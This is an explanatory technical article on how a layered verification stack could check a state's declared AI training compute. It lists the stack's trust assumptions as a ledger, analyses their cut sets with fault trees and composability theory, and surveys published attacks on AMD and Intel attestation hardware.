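# The combined trust assumptions of a layered AI verification stack

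## What is a layered AI verification stack, and what counts as a trust assumption?

AI verification means checking claims about how someone trains or runs AI systems without relying on that party's word. A claim may concern the data in a training run, the tests a model passed, or the computing power ("compute") used. A layered verification stack uses several technical tools to check one claim, because each tool supplies evidence that the others cannot. For a training run, the tools can be secure hardware, succinct cryptographic proofs, hash-based logs and public randomness. Each tool works only if certain things are true that nobody checks along the way, and a claim that needs all four tools depends on all of those things being true.

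Compute is a natural thing to verify because governments already base rules on it. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of around 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of training), and a US executive order used 10^26 until it was revoked in 2025. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, preprint, June 2026) points out that both regimes rely on developers' own reports.

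Rival states need stronger assurance. A government that limits its own AI training loses ground if the other side signs the same limit and ignores it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states may therefore refuse any limit they cannot see their rivals keep. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides forgo a deal that would benefit both. It also points to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which new ways of checking missiles helped make possible. The most convincing evidence about an AI system, such as its weights, data and code, is also what a state most wants to keep secret. The report calls this the transparency-security tradeoff, and it is why the tools below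 use hashes and proofs instead of open inspection.

### The running example

State P has declared a large training run and promised that it will use no more than an agreed number of FLOP. State V wants to check. P is the prover, the party whose work is under examination, and V is the verifier. An agreement could also set its limit as a processing speed, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes, but here the cap is a total for one run. The procedure follows the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues:

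1. Before training, P publishes a single hash, a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes. It covers P's private training specification, its starting weights, its dataset and its promised limits.
2. During training, network cards in the cluster hash the traffic between servers. Each card also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running.
3. At every training step the chips compute Merkle roots of intermediate results. A Merkle root is one hash that commits P to a large set of values, any of which P can later open and prove to be part of the set. P posts the roots to a public log.
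4. Once the log is frozen, a random value from a public beacon determines which steps P must open.
5. P reruns those steps from saved weights and uses a zkVM, a virtual machine that produces short proofs about the programs it runs, to prove that the logged values are what the declared procedure yields.

In symbols, the opening commitment is

$$h = H\big(H(\text{spec}) \,\|\, R(W_0) \,\|\, R(\text{data}) \,\|\, H(\text{claims})\big)$$

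where $H$ is the hash function, $R$ a Merkle root, $W_0$ the starting weights and $\|$ means joining strings end to end. The cap sits inside "claims". Each proof then carries a running total,

$$F(t) = F(t-1) + F_{\text{step}}(\text{spec}, t), \qquad F(t) \le \text{cap}.$$

The compute used by a step, $F_{\text{step}}$, comes from the declared specification rather than from a measurement on the chips. The total is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the cluster ran the declared procedure and nothing else.

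P could break the cap by training a larger model than it declared, using more data, or running more steps. A larger model has weights of the wrong shape, so P cannot open them correctly against its own commitment. Undeclared data fails in a similar way at any sampled step that used it. If P kept training past the last logged step, no proof about logged steps would reveal it, but the network cards would, because they would have counted more messages than the log accounts for.

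V cannot learn from any of this whether P has a second, undeclared data centre. Baker and colleagues treat detecting hidden facilities as a separate goal of verification, and the claim in the example concerns only the declared run. The design is also still a proposal, with an estimated 36 months to a deployable proof of concept and thirteen listed open problems. It covers only the pre-training of dense models, in which every parameter takes part in every calculation. It would need extensions to cover mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, both common at the frontier.

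### What each layer contributes

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor region that shields code and data from the rest of the machine and, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), from the machine's owner. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, pairs the TEE with remote attestation, which lets a distant user check that the environment is genuine and runs the right software. In the terms of *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, the network card is the "attester" and V is the "relying party" that acts on the result. (The IETF's "verifier" is whoever appraises the evidence, which may or may not be V.) Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base the card's attestation on secure boot and a device identity, and leave a full TEE around its secret key as an upgrade. V relies on the card's maker in either case. In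 return, V gets a link to a physical machine. Without an independent observer, P could invent a consistent set of commitments for a computation that never took place. But the card monitors only the traffic between servers, not the traffic inside them, and it cannot check whether the arithmetic was right. V also cannot simply put the whole run inside TEEs, because current versions are typically unsuitable for training the largest models, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a workshop that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May.

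A succinct argument, which is a short cryptographic proof that a computation was correct, is used to verify the arithmetic. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that checking one usually takes far less work than redoing the computation. Cryptographers say "argument" rather than "proof" because the guarantee holds only against cheats with bounded computing power. In the example, the zkVM takes the values from P's rerun, confirms that they match the logged Merkle roots, and checks a random selection of the operations that connect them, without repeating the training step. P can combine the results into a single file of about 200 kilobytes that keeps the model's architecture private. The argument cannot establish where the committed values came from, and a proof can be valid even if they were invented, so the design also needs the cards. Proving also takes so much computation that P proves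 only a sample of steps, so V needs some way to stop P from editing the record or steering the sample.

An append-only log makes later edits detectable. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so P cannot change step 500 without changing everything after it. Once V signs the last entry, P is bound to the values it posted. The log does not ensure that those values were true, or that P still holds the data it needs to open old entries.

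The beacon is a service meant to prevent steering by publishing random values that nobody should be able to predict. P and V agree before training how a later value will select the steps to check. If P knew the selection early, it could run those steps honestly and cheat on the rest. The beacon is an option in the variant of the protocol that audits the run one window at a time. In the main version, V supplies the randomness from a seed that it commits to in advance and reveals after the freeze. A beacon doesn't verify any steps, and even a perfect one leaves some chance that the sample misses every bad step.

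Much of the policy literature uses "layer" differently. Baker and colleagues describe six layers: security features built into AI chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They intend a full version of each to verify compliance by itself, so that a cheat must get past all six. The four layers in the running example lack this redundancy, because each fills a gap that the others leave, and a cheat may need to defeat only one. Adding a layer of Baker's kind makes V safer, but each tool that the example's claim depends on adds to what V has to believe.

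### Five kinds of trust assumption

A trust assumption is a statement that must be true for a guarantee to hold but that the protocol does not check. One example is that nobody can find two different sets with the same Merkle root. V never tests this during the protocol, and if it were false, every check could pass on a fraudulent run. The statement that a value belongs to the set behind a given root is not a trust assumption, because the zkVM checks it.

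Good tools reduce the number of trust assumptions but don't eliminate them. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge audits of software and acknowledges that they move trust elsewhere. The auditor no longer has to trust the prover, but has to trust the cryptography and the link between the proof and the real artefact. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) acknowledges that secure hardware also moves trust. Trust moves to five kinds of place.

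Some assumptions are about mathematical hardness. P must not be able to open one published root to two different sets of values, which depends on collisions in a hash function being hard to find. Nobody has proved that they are, but cryptographers believe it because their attempts to find collisions have failed.

Other trust assumptions concern an idealised model. In the example, P's software generates the random challenges for its own proof by hashing the exchange so far, which is called the Fiat–Shamir transformation. The security analysis treats the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary function that returns a fresh random value for every new input. Unlike a hardness assumption, which may be true, this assumption is false for every real hash function, because a real one is a fixed public program. V has to believe that the difference never helps anyone cheat.

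Physical assumptions concern places, cables and devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world. It lists physical monitoring of the building among its assumptions, because one unmonitored cable would bypass the taps. In the running example, V relies on the network cards in a similar way. If some servers can exchange data by another route, the cards' hashes are accurate but omit that traffic.

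Implementation assumptions are that software and circuits do what their designs require. *Show Me You Comply* treats its proof software as trusted and leaves a compromised host out of scope. If the zkVM's multiplication circuit omitted a rounding check, P might prove a false step even though every theorem about the proof system remained true.

Institutional assumptions are about people and organisations. *Hardware-rooted attestation* lists several: the vendor's endorsement of its devices, the independence of whoever appraises the evidence, the supply chain and the handling of keys. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) says that when several parties run the same computation and settle disagreements afterwards, one of them must be honest. Institutional assumptions may be the hardest kind to accept between states. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*,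 Cankaya thinks rivals are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own.

A single device can require several kinds of trust assumption. To accept a hash from a network card, V must believe that nobody can forge the card's signature (hardness), that its firmware has no exploitable bug (implementation), that nobody has opened and altered it (physical) and that the maker has not given P a signing key (institutional). Sorting the assumptions is useful because each kind needs different evidence. Thirty years of failed attacks on a signature scheme, for example, give V no evidence about whether the card was properly guarded.

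### Three guarantees

Which assumptions matter also depends on what they protect. Soundness means that V accepts a false claim only with a small, stated probability. Confidentiality means that V learns nothing about P's secrets beyond what the two agreed. Availability means that an honest P can complete the check and be accepted. V cares most about soundness and P about confidentiality, while both suffer if an honest run fails. Cankaya and colleagues show this division in their diagrams by using one colour for components whose correct behaviour the verifier depends on and another for those the prover depends on.

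Two secrets in the running example show how much the lists can differ. In the version without a beacon, V's audit seed must stay hidden from P until the log is frozen. If it leaks before then, P knows where to cheat and soundness fails, but P's model is as private as before. The key the network cards use to hash traffic must stay hidden from V. If it leaks, V can test guesses about P's traffic against the published hashes, which damages confidentiality but gives P no new way to cheat. "What the two agreed" also needs spelling out, because even a perfect zero-knowledge proof leaves a public record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect V to be able to infer the model's number of layers and approximate size.

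Availability also depends on assumptions, which are easy to overlook because they can fail without anyone cheating. P's rerun of a sampled step must match the original bit for bit, but ordinary AI chips add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding. In the preprint's figures, forcing a fixed order slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. P must also keep any data it may have to open. For a 405-billion-parameter model, the weights from 100 steps fill about 81 terabytes. If a check can reach back over the whole run, P must either store everything or be able to recreate it exactly. If P cannot open a sampled step, V must reject under the protocol and cannot draw another step, since otherwise P could claim to have lost any incriminating ones. This rule protects soundness, but it also means that V rejects an honest P that lost the data to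 a disk failure.

Cankaya points out that this is also a political problem, because V cannot tell from a mismatched hash whether the cause was fraud, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The agreement will soon collapse if V treats every mismatch as a violation, but a cheater can pass off fraud as an accident if V excuses them.

The same component can appear on more than one list, with a different assumption each time. For example, a beacon operator can defeat soundness by telling P the random value early, or defeat availability by no longer publishing. An entry that read only "the beacon works" would not show that V has to guard against both.

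## How is the full list of assumptions written down?

An assumption ledger is the written list of everything V must believe before accepting a claim. To write one, V states the claim, splits it into sub-claims, lists what each sub-claim rests on, and joins the lists with "and" and "or". The result is a Boolean formula, which is true or false depending on which assumptions hold. V can use the formula to work out which failures, alone or together, would let P cheat.

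### From the claim to eleven assumptions

The wording of the claim determines which assumptions go on the list. Suppose P trains a model for months on hidden machines, then declares the resulting weights as the starting point of a new, modest run. The claim "the logged steps stayed under the cap" would be true but of little use to V. This ledger therefore uses a broader claim, that P used no more than the agreed number of FLOP to train the declared model, wherever it did the work. The broader claim requires V to make an extra assumption, because none of the four tools can detect machines outside the declared cluster.

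Five sub-claims together support the claim:

1. The hashes from the network cards cover all the traffic between P's real servers.
2. The logged values are what the declared procedure yields.
3. P could not edit the log, or foresee which steps it would have to open.
4. V's own checking software works.
5. P did no part of the training elsewhere.

The chance that V's random sample misses every bad step can be calculated, so it belongs with the error probabilities rather than in the ledger.

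V can find the assumptions under a sub-claim by going through each check in the protocol and listing what it doesn't establish. For example, *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a design for verifying training from a recorded transcript. The verifier rejects a run if its opening attestations don't carry a valid signature from a known build of the software. Passing this check doesn't show that the signing key hasn't been stolen or that the build behaves as its programmers intended, so V records both as assumptions in the ledger.

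*Assumption-Driven Design* (Loscocco, Gregory and Meushaw, 2018), by three analysts at the US National Security Agency, recommends asking three questions about every component. The first is what must be true of the component for it to do its job. For a network card, its protected memory must keep the signing key secret. The second is what must be true of the component for others to rely on it. The card must sit on every link between servers, with no cable bypassing it. The third is what must be true of the things the component relies on. The maker's root key, which certifies each card as genuine, must never have certified a fake. These answers are the first three lines of the ledger below, and the same questions about the other components produce the rest. The evidence and expiry entries are illustrative.

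| | Assumption | Kind | Evidence | Who relies on it | What breaks | Would V notice? | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The maker's root key has certified only genuine cards | Institutional | Audits of the maker's key handling | V | Soundness | No | After a year, or if the maker changes hands |
| A2 | Nobody can read or alter a card's protected memory | Physical, implementation | Laboratory attacks on sample cards | V and P | Soundness, confidentiality | No | On any new published attack |
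| A3 | No traffic between servers bypasses the cards | Physical | Site inspections, cable maps | V | Soundness | Only by inspection | On any rewiring |
| A4 | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | Hardness | Years of failed attacks | V | Soundness | Only if the attacker publishes | After a few years |
| A5 | Treating the hash function as a random oracle conceals no attack | Idealised model | Failed attacks on similar proof systems | V and P | Soundness, confidentiality | No | On any new published attack |
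| A6 | The zkVM's circuit accepts the declared arithmetic and nothing else | Implementation | Code review, formal proofs | V and P | Soundness, availability | Only if an honest proof fails | With each new version |
| A7 | Enough log witnesses are honest that everyone sees the same log | Institutional | The witnesses' independence from P | V | Soundness | Yes, if readers compare copies | When a witness joins or leaves |
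| A8 | Too few beacon operators collude to predict or steer the value | Institutional | Who the operators are and who pays them | V | Soundness | No | When an operator changes |
| A9 | The log closed before anyone could know the beacon's value | Implementation | Timestamps from separate clocks | V | Soundness | If the clocks disagree | At each draw |
| A10 | V's checking software accepts only valid proofs | Implementation | A second program by another team | V | Soundness | No | With each new version |
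| A11 | P has no undeclared cluster that contributed to the training | Physical | Intelligence, power monitoring, chip sales | V | Soundness | Only from outside evidence | After a few months |

A log witness is an independent party that countersigns the state of the log, so that P cannot show one version to V and another to someone else. A beacon can have several operators who produce each value jointly, and the threshold in A8 is the number of them who must cooperate to control the beacon.

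The evidence column needs the most scrutiny because some reasons to believe an assumption are better than others. In his Communications of the ACM column *Putting Trust in Security Engineering*, the computer scientist Fred Schneider distinguishes three bases for trust. An axiomatic basis is faith in a company's reputation, which has nothing to do with the artefact itself. An analytic basis comes from testing or proof, and one person can pass it to another by sharing the method and its results. A synthesized basis comes from the way components fit together, as when a firewall lets a program meet only requests it can handle. The difference matters between rival states because P may trust the maker of the cards but cannot transfer that trust to V, whereas it can give V a test suite or a machine-checkable proof. Loscocco and colleagues would also give each line a confidence level (low, medium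 or high) and set a threshold that level must reach before the designers consider the design complete.

The column for who relies on each assumption keeps the verifier's interests distinct from the prover's. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an earlier proposal for compute monitoring, has a cluster re-check parts of a training run without showing the verifier the inputs. The verifier has to trust that the cluster computes correctly, while the prover has to trust that it leaks nothing. The prover establishes this by verifying that the cluster has no outside connection or persistent storage.

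Five of the eleven lines have a plain "No" under "Would V notice?". For instance, if P has a forged card certificate, V sees the same successful check as in an honest run. V has to examine these assumptions before relying on them, because the protocol won't detect a violation afterwards.

### The formula and its cut sets

When a claim needs two sub-claims, V takes the union of their lists. The hash function in A4 appears under three of the sub-claims, because the cards hash traffic, the zkVM opens Merkle roots and the log chains its entries together. The separate lists have thirteen entries in all, but the union has eleven because A4 counts once. The condition for soundness is

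$$S = A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge A_3 \wedge \dots \wedge A_{11},$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". If $S$ is true, soundness holds. If $S$ is false, P may still be honest, or may not know about the weakness, but V no longer has the guarantee.

A cut set is a smallest set of assumptions whose joint failure breaks the guarantee. To find the cut sets, V negates the formula, multiplies it out into a list of alternatives, and deletes any alternative that contains a shorter one. With $\neg$ for "not" and $\vee$ for "or", the negation of $S$ is

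$$\neg S = \neg A_1 \vee \neg A_2 \vee \dots \vee \neg A_{11}.$$

Each of the eleven terms is enough by itself to make $\neg S$ true, so each forms a cut set with one member, and all eleven assumptions are single points of failure.

"Or" enters the formula when either of two things would be enough. Suppose V installs a second hardware witness, a device from a different maker that sits on the same links and hashes the same traffic. V accepts a run only if both devices report hashes that match the log. Let $B_1$ be the assumption that the second maker's root key is safe and $B_2$ that the second device's memory is. P now has to defeat both devices, so one sound device is enough for V:

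$$S' = \big[(A_1 \wedge A_2) \vee (B_1 \wedge B_2)\big] \wedge A_3 \wedge \dots \wedge A_{11}.$$

Negating the bracket gives $(\neg A_1 \vee \neg A_2) \wedge (\neg B_1 \vee \neg B_2)$, which expands into the four pairs $\{A_1,B_1\}$, $\{A_1,B_2\}$, $\{A_2,B_1\}$ and $\{A_2,B_2\}$. The other nine assumptions remain single points of failure. They include $A_3$, because a cable that bypasses one device also bypasses the other.

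V's position has improved even though its ledger lines and cut sets have each increased from eleven to thirteen, so the number of assumptions is a poor measure of risk. The improvement depends on the two devices failing independently, which they would not if both makers bought the same flawed chip.

The "or" comes from the acceptance rule, which requires both devices to match the log. If V accepted a run whenever *either* device matched, P would need to corrupt only one of them. The bracket would become $A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge B_1 \wedge B_2$, and V would have thirteen single points of failure, more than it had with one device. V might still be tempted by this looser rule, because under the strict one a fault in either device blocks an honest P.

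Confidentiality has its own formula. With one device, P has to believe that the device leaks nothing about the traffic it hashes. The second device sees the same traffic, so P has to believe this about both. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the two assumptions, the relevant part of P's formula changes from $C_1$ to $C_1 \wedge C_2$, which adds a single point of failure. P and V have to agree on whether giving V a backup device is worth the added risk to P.

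### Fault trees, assurance cases and truth maintenance

Safety engineers have long drawn this kind of formula as a fault tree, with the disaster at the top and the failures that could cause it below. The two main connectors, described in IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*, are the OR gate, which passes a failure upward if any of its inputs fails, and the AND gate, which does so only if all of them fail. The tree swaps the ANDs and ORs in $S$, because a claim that needs two assumptions fails if either one does.

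Unlike the bare formula, a fault tree can give probabilities or failure rates for its lowest entries. It also has a symbol for an "undeveloped" event, one whose causes nobody has analysed because they are out of scope or data is missing. A verification ledger needs that symbol too, since V may have no good evidence about what happens inside a card factory and should record that gap.

The standard manual is the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Haasl, Roberts and colleagues, 1981), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published two years after the Three Mile Island accident. NASA was slower to adopt such methods, according to its own *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). An early calculation produced an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged NASA from further quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. States could similarly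 be tempted to drop a ledger if they dislike the result.

An assurance case gives the reasons for accepting a fault tree, which shows only how failures combine. *A Sample Security Assurance Case Pattern* (Hong Fong and Wheeler, 2018) uses the international standard's definition, in which an assurance case contains a top-level claim, a systematic argument for it, and the evidence and explicit assumptions that support the argument. Hong Fong and Wheeler prefer this to a checklist, which does not show how issues relate to one another or whether it covers all of them. Security is especially hard to cover because it is a negative property. V wants to know that P could never get a false claim through, but a test can show only that the system did not fail on one occasion.

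In the running example, the step from the five sub-claims to the claim is the argument that most needs writing down. Someone has to show that every way of exceeding the cap would make at least one of the five false. A larger model or undeclared data contradicts the second sub-claim, extra steps on the declared cluster create traffic that contradicts the first, and work on hidden machines contradicts the fifth. If P found a way to exceed the cap without contradicting any of the five, V could be deceived even if all eleven assumptions held.

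Assurance cases are usually documents, and documents go out of date. A truth maintenance system is a program that tracks which conclusions still stand as beliefs change. de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, labelled every conclusion with the smallest consistent sets of assumptions from which it follows, which he called environments. The claim in the two-device stack has two:

$$\{A_1, A_2, A_3, \dots, A_{11}\} \quad\text{and}\quad \{B_1, B_2, A_3, \dots, A_{11}\}.$$

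V can read the cut sets directly from such a label, since each is a smallest set that includes at least one member of every environment. V can also use the label to update its analysis when an assumption fails. If someone steals the first maker's root key, V deletes the environment containing $A_1$. The second environment still supports the claim, but $B_1$ and $B_2$ are now single points of failure. If there were only one device, no environment would be left. In either case, the sub-claim about arithmetic, which rests on A4, A5 and A6, is unaffected, and V does not need to restart its analysis.

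De Kleer also kept a list of "nogoods", sets of assumptions that cannot all be true. His interest came partly from troubleshooting electronic circuits, where the troubleshooter assumes that each component works, and a contradiction between predictions and measurements narrows the fault to a few components. V can narrow down a fault in the same way if its two devices report different hashes for the same traffic. Unless a random hardware error caused the mismatch, at least one of $A_1$, $A_2$, $B_1$ and $B_2$ is false.

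Thirteen assumptions are few enough to handle on paper. But finding the smallest supports for a conclusion is NP-hard in general (Reiter and de Kleer, 1987), so no known method solves every large case quickly. The number of minimal clauses the program may have to store can also grow exponentially with the number of variables. A full ledger with hundreds of lines for firmware, factories and staff would need software, and V would then have to trust that software too.

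### Hardware assumptions as axioms

In the methods so far, a person decides which assumptions support which sub-claim. *Understanding Attestation*, by Guttman and Ramsdell, automates part of this work. It studies attestation in SGX, Intel's version of a TEE, where the protected regions are called enclaves. A remote user sends the signed statement about an enclave to an Intel server, which confirms that the signature came from a key Intel issued.

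Guttman and Ramsdell gave a protocol-analysis program called CPSA a description of these messages and asked it what must have happened if the user's check succeeds. The program assumes that an attacker controls the network and that hardware and software misbehave whenever it suits the attacker, except where an explicit rule forbids it. Three rules were enough to reach the intended conclusion:

1. If a processor with an uncompromised secret issues a statement about an enclave, that enclave exists on that processor.
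2. If Intel's server approves a signature, the signing key came from Intel and nobody has compromised it.
3. If a processor signs with a key that came from Intel, its own internal secret is also uncompromised.

The researchers then removed the rules to see what each contributed. Without rule 1, the program could still trace every message, but it could not conclude that the enclave existed. Without rule 3, it also lost the step in which the processor issues its statement. Without rule 2, it could establish only that the server had answered. The program thus derived what breaks if an assumption is false, whereas an ordinary ledger entry describes it.

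The analysis does not show that the rules are true, and Guttman and Ramsdell say they offer no evidence for them. In a footnote, they report that a known attack on out-of-order execution, a technique processors use to save time, had already falsified rule 2 for SGX at the time. The deduction remained valid, but a user of real SGX hardware could not rely on its conclusion. They also acknowledge that nothing stops an analyst from writing "wishful-thinking rules". They advise reusing rules that have already survived scrutiny and keeping each one simple enough that a known property of the system or a test could show that it is wrong.

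Guttman and Ramsdell's *Understanding Attestation* sorts its rules by what could justify them. Hardware rules restate the manufacturer's claims about its processor, trust rules concern how organisations handle keys, and attestation rules describe the behaviour of particular code. Code can be analysed, but V cannot examine the organisation running Intel's server in the same way, because no attestation shows what that server is running. A longer version of the paper includes a design in which an enterprise checks a processor with Intel once and bases later attestations on its own keys. That design needs four further rules, two about the enterprise's key management and two about the enclave's code.

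### When it is valid to merge the lists

Taking the union of two tools' lists presupposes that each tool still works alongside the other. That can be false even when both tools are secure alone. Guttman and Ramsdell's definition of an uncompromised key shows how, because it requires both that nobody else can use the key and that the owner uses it only as the protocol dictates.

If a network card used one key both to attest to its software and to sign log entries, the attestation analysis and the log analysis would both include the line "the card's key is uncompromised". A union of the two lists would keep only one copy. But the line means in the first analysis that the card signs only attestations, and in the second that it signs only log entries, so the two assumptions cannot both be true. P might be able to get the card to sign a log entry that V would then accept as an attestation. Using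 separate keys would prevent this, as would tagging each message with its purpose.

Cryptographers deal with the general problem through universal composability, a framework that Ran Canetti introduced in 2001. They begin by describing an ideal functionality, an imaginary service that does the job perfectly by definition. An ideal log, for example, would simply never allow changes. They then compare two worlds. In the real world, an attacker $\mathcal{A}$ interferes with the actual protocol $\Pi$. In the ideal world, a simulator $\mathcal{S}$ has access only to the ideal service $\mathcal{F}$. An environment $\mathcal{Z}$, which stands for everything else that is going on, chooses the inputs, observes the outputs and tries to tell which world it is in. The protocol is secure if for every attacker there is a simulator such that no environment can tell the difference:

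$$\mathrm{EXEC}_{\Pi,\mathcal{A},\mathcal{Z}} \approx \mathrm{EXEC}_{\mathcal{F},\mathcal{S},\mathcal{Z}}.$$

*Universal Composability is Robust Compilation* (2019) explains that anything an attacker can do to the real protocol is then also possible against the ideal service, which is secure by construction. The environment can include any other protocols, so the guarantee still holds when they run at the same time. This gives the composition theorem, which lets a designer analyse a large system as if it used the ideal service and then substitute the real protocol. V can therefore replace the ledger entry "the log behaves ideally" with the assumptions behind the real log, without analysing the rest of the stack again.

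The original theorem does not cover protocols that share a resource, and the tools in the example share several. *Universally Composable Simultaneous Broadcast against a Dishonest Majority and Applications* (2023) lists a random oracle, a public-key infrastructure and a global clock as typical shared setups, and the example's ledger relies on something like each of them in A5, A1 and A9, respectively. *Smart contracts meet quantum cryptography* (2019) notes that two protocols can each meet Canetti's definition and yet undermine each other when they use the same setup.

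An extension from 2007 fixes this by making the shared resource part of the definition. *Glass-Vault* (2022) describes the extension's aim as preventing bad interactions even with protocols chosen adaptively to exploit the common setup. A later version allows global resources within the standard framework, and *UC, Categorically* (2026) restates its condition compactly. To replace an ideal component $s$ with a real component $r$ when both use a shared resource $\gamma$, the proof must show that $r$ together with $\gamma$ is as good as $s$ together with $\gamma$, not just that $r$ is as good as $s$.

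Rafael Pass, Elaine Shi and Florian Tramèr applied this approach to secure hardware in their 2017 paper *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*. They treated the maker's signing key as a shared resource, since any protocol can use attestations from the same maker's chips. They showed that two parties cannot carry out arbitrary joint computations in a composable way if only one of them has a secure processor. This does not rule out the running example, because verification is a narrower task, but it means a designer can't assume that attested hardware will combine safely with everything else.

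V can therefore merge the lists with confidence only if someone has proved that the components compose given what they share. Without that proof, V must add a twelfth assumption to the ledger, that the tools do not interfere with one another, and this is another single point of failure. The proof would cover protocols but not buildings, so A3 and A11 would still need physical evidence.

### The objection that no ledger is ever complete

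Critics can reasonably object that the most dangerous assumption is the one nobody thought to write down. The history of computer security supports this objection. Schneider gives the example of Spectre, an attack on processors that run instructions in advance and cancel them if they turn out not to be needed. Designers had assumed that programs could learn nothing from the cancelled work, but it left traces in the processor's memory cache that an attacker could detect through timing. Loscocco and colleagues mention experiments in which sound waves made a device's motion sensor give false readings. They accept that deciding when a list is complete is a human judgement that may need revisiting.

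An incomplete ledger is still informative, because missing assumptions can hide cut sets but can't invalidate the ones V has found. Suppose V discovers an assumption $X$ that the claim has needed all along. Every cut set V had already found is still a cut set, since the same failures still break the guarantee, and $X$ only adds new ones. The eleven single points of failure in the example are therefore real, however many others V has missed. But V can't treat a short list as reassurance. The second hardware witness turned A1 and A2 into pairs, but an unlisted weakness common to both devices would be a single point of failure that the formula does not show.

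Some kinds of completeness are also achievable. De Kleer's labels are complete relative to the reasoning steps entered, so the program misses no consequence of those steps. Guttman and Ramsdell found their rules by noting what CPSA could not prove and supplying what was missing. If CPSA reaches the conclusion, the rules are sufficient for the system as modeled. People still have to find anything the model leaves out, such as an attacker who measures a processor's timing. Loscocco and colleagues suggest that designers imagine an adversary in total control of each component in turn, without first asking whether such an adversary is realistic.

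A written list also makes it easier to see when an old assumption has lapsed. Loscocco and colleagues give the example of an office network that adds wireless access. The wired network depended on eight assumptions about connectivity, including that only enterprise machines could see internal traffic. Wireless signals pass through walls, so that assumption becomes false. An engineer without the list may never have known that the old network's security depended on its cables. State P will also change its cluster by replacing chips and updating firmware, and each change is a reason to go through the ledger again.

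However, P can read a ledger as a list of targets. Schneider writes that "assumptions are potential vulnerabilities", because an attacker can succeed by making one false. But a capable P would search for weak assumptions even without a ledger, and V's testers need the list to know which failures to try first.

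## What does secure hardware ask the verifier to trust?

Lines A1 to A3 of the ledger concern the network cards. V accepts their hashes because each card attests to its software. Server processors from AMD and Intel attest in a similar way, and researchers have published many attacks on them. Those attacks are good evidence of how assumptions like A1 and A2 fail in practice, though they do not prove that any particular network card is weak.

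### From the fused key to the signed report

AMD's version of the TEE, called SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on someone else's hardware. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how a remote user can learn what such a machine is running. If V were that user, it would have to believe something at every step:

1. During manufacture, AMD sets a secret in the chip's fuses. V must believe that AMD put no backdoor in the silicon and that nobody kept a copy of the secret.
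2. When the chip starts, a small security processor derives a signing key from the secret and the version number of its firmware. V must believe that nobody can extract the secret or the key.
3. AMD issues a certificate for the key, backed by a chain of certificates that ends at AMD's root key. V must believe that AMD certifies only keys in genuine chips, as in A1.
4. The security processor hashes the software as it loads. This hash is called the measurement. V must believe that the firmware hashes what it really loads, and that nobody can find different software with the same hash.
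5. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the firmware version and a fresh value from V, so that P cannot reuse an old report. V must believe that nobody can forge the signature, and that the measurement it expects belongs to software it has good reason to accept.

Intel's chain has an extra link. Each processor has its own certification key, and Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* describes an enclave that uses this key to certify the keys that sign reports. Anyone who steals a certification key can therefore create new signing keys that V will accept.

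If V accepts these beliefs, it needs to trust almost no one else. AMD's design treats the host's operating system, its administrators and the network as hostile. Asad and colleagues describe the result as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one.

### Cryptography inside the chip

The version number in step 2 is there to stop a particular trick. P could install old firmware with a known flaw, use the flaw to steal the signing key, and then claim to be running the latest version. AMD's answer is to give each version a different key. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, set out the derivation, which for one layer of firmware amounts to

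$$s_{i-1} = H(s_i), \qquad s_v = H^{\,255-v}(s_{255}),$$

where $s_{255}$ is the secret in the fuses, $v$ is the firmware version and $H^n$ means applying the hash function $n$ times. Version 10 receives $s_{10}$. It can compute $s_9$ by hashing once more, but to get $s_{11}$ it would have to run the hash backwards. The design therefore assumes that $H$ is hard to reverse and that $s_{255}$ stays secret, since anyone who has $s_{255}$ can compute the keys for every version.

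Shen and Qin extracted that secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips using software alone. They exploited a firmware flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 and weak protection of the fuses, which let them forge reports for any firmware version. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on the earlier flaw. That should not reassure V, because the hash chain was meant to contain the damage from flaws in old firmware. V could refuse first-generation chips, but only if it knew about the attack.

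Another AMD flaw, CVE-2024-56161, disclosed in February 2025, shows that trusting hardware can include an unstated assumption about cryptography. The flaw concerned microcode, the lowest layer of firmware, which translates instructions into operations on the silicon. The processor is meant to accept a microcode update only if AMD signed it. Shen and Qin, who call the attack EntrySign, attribute it to insecure cryptography in the update mechanism. An attacker could load microcode of their choosing, which undermined the protections that depended on the microcode. AMD has since issued updates.

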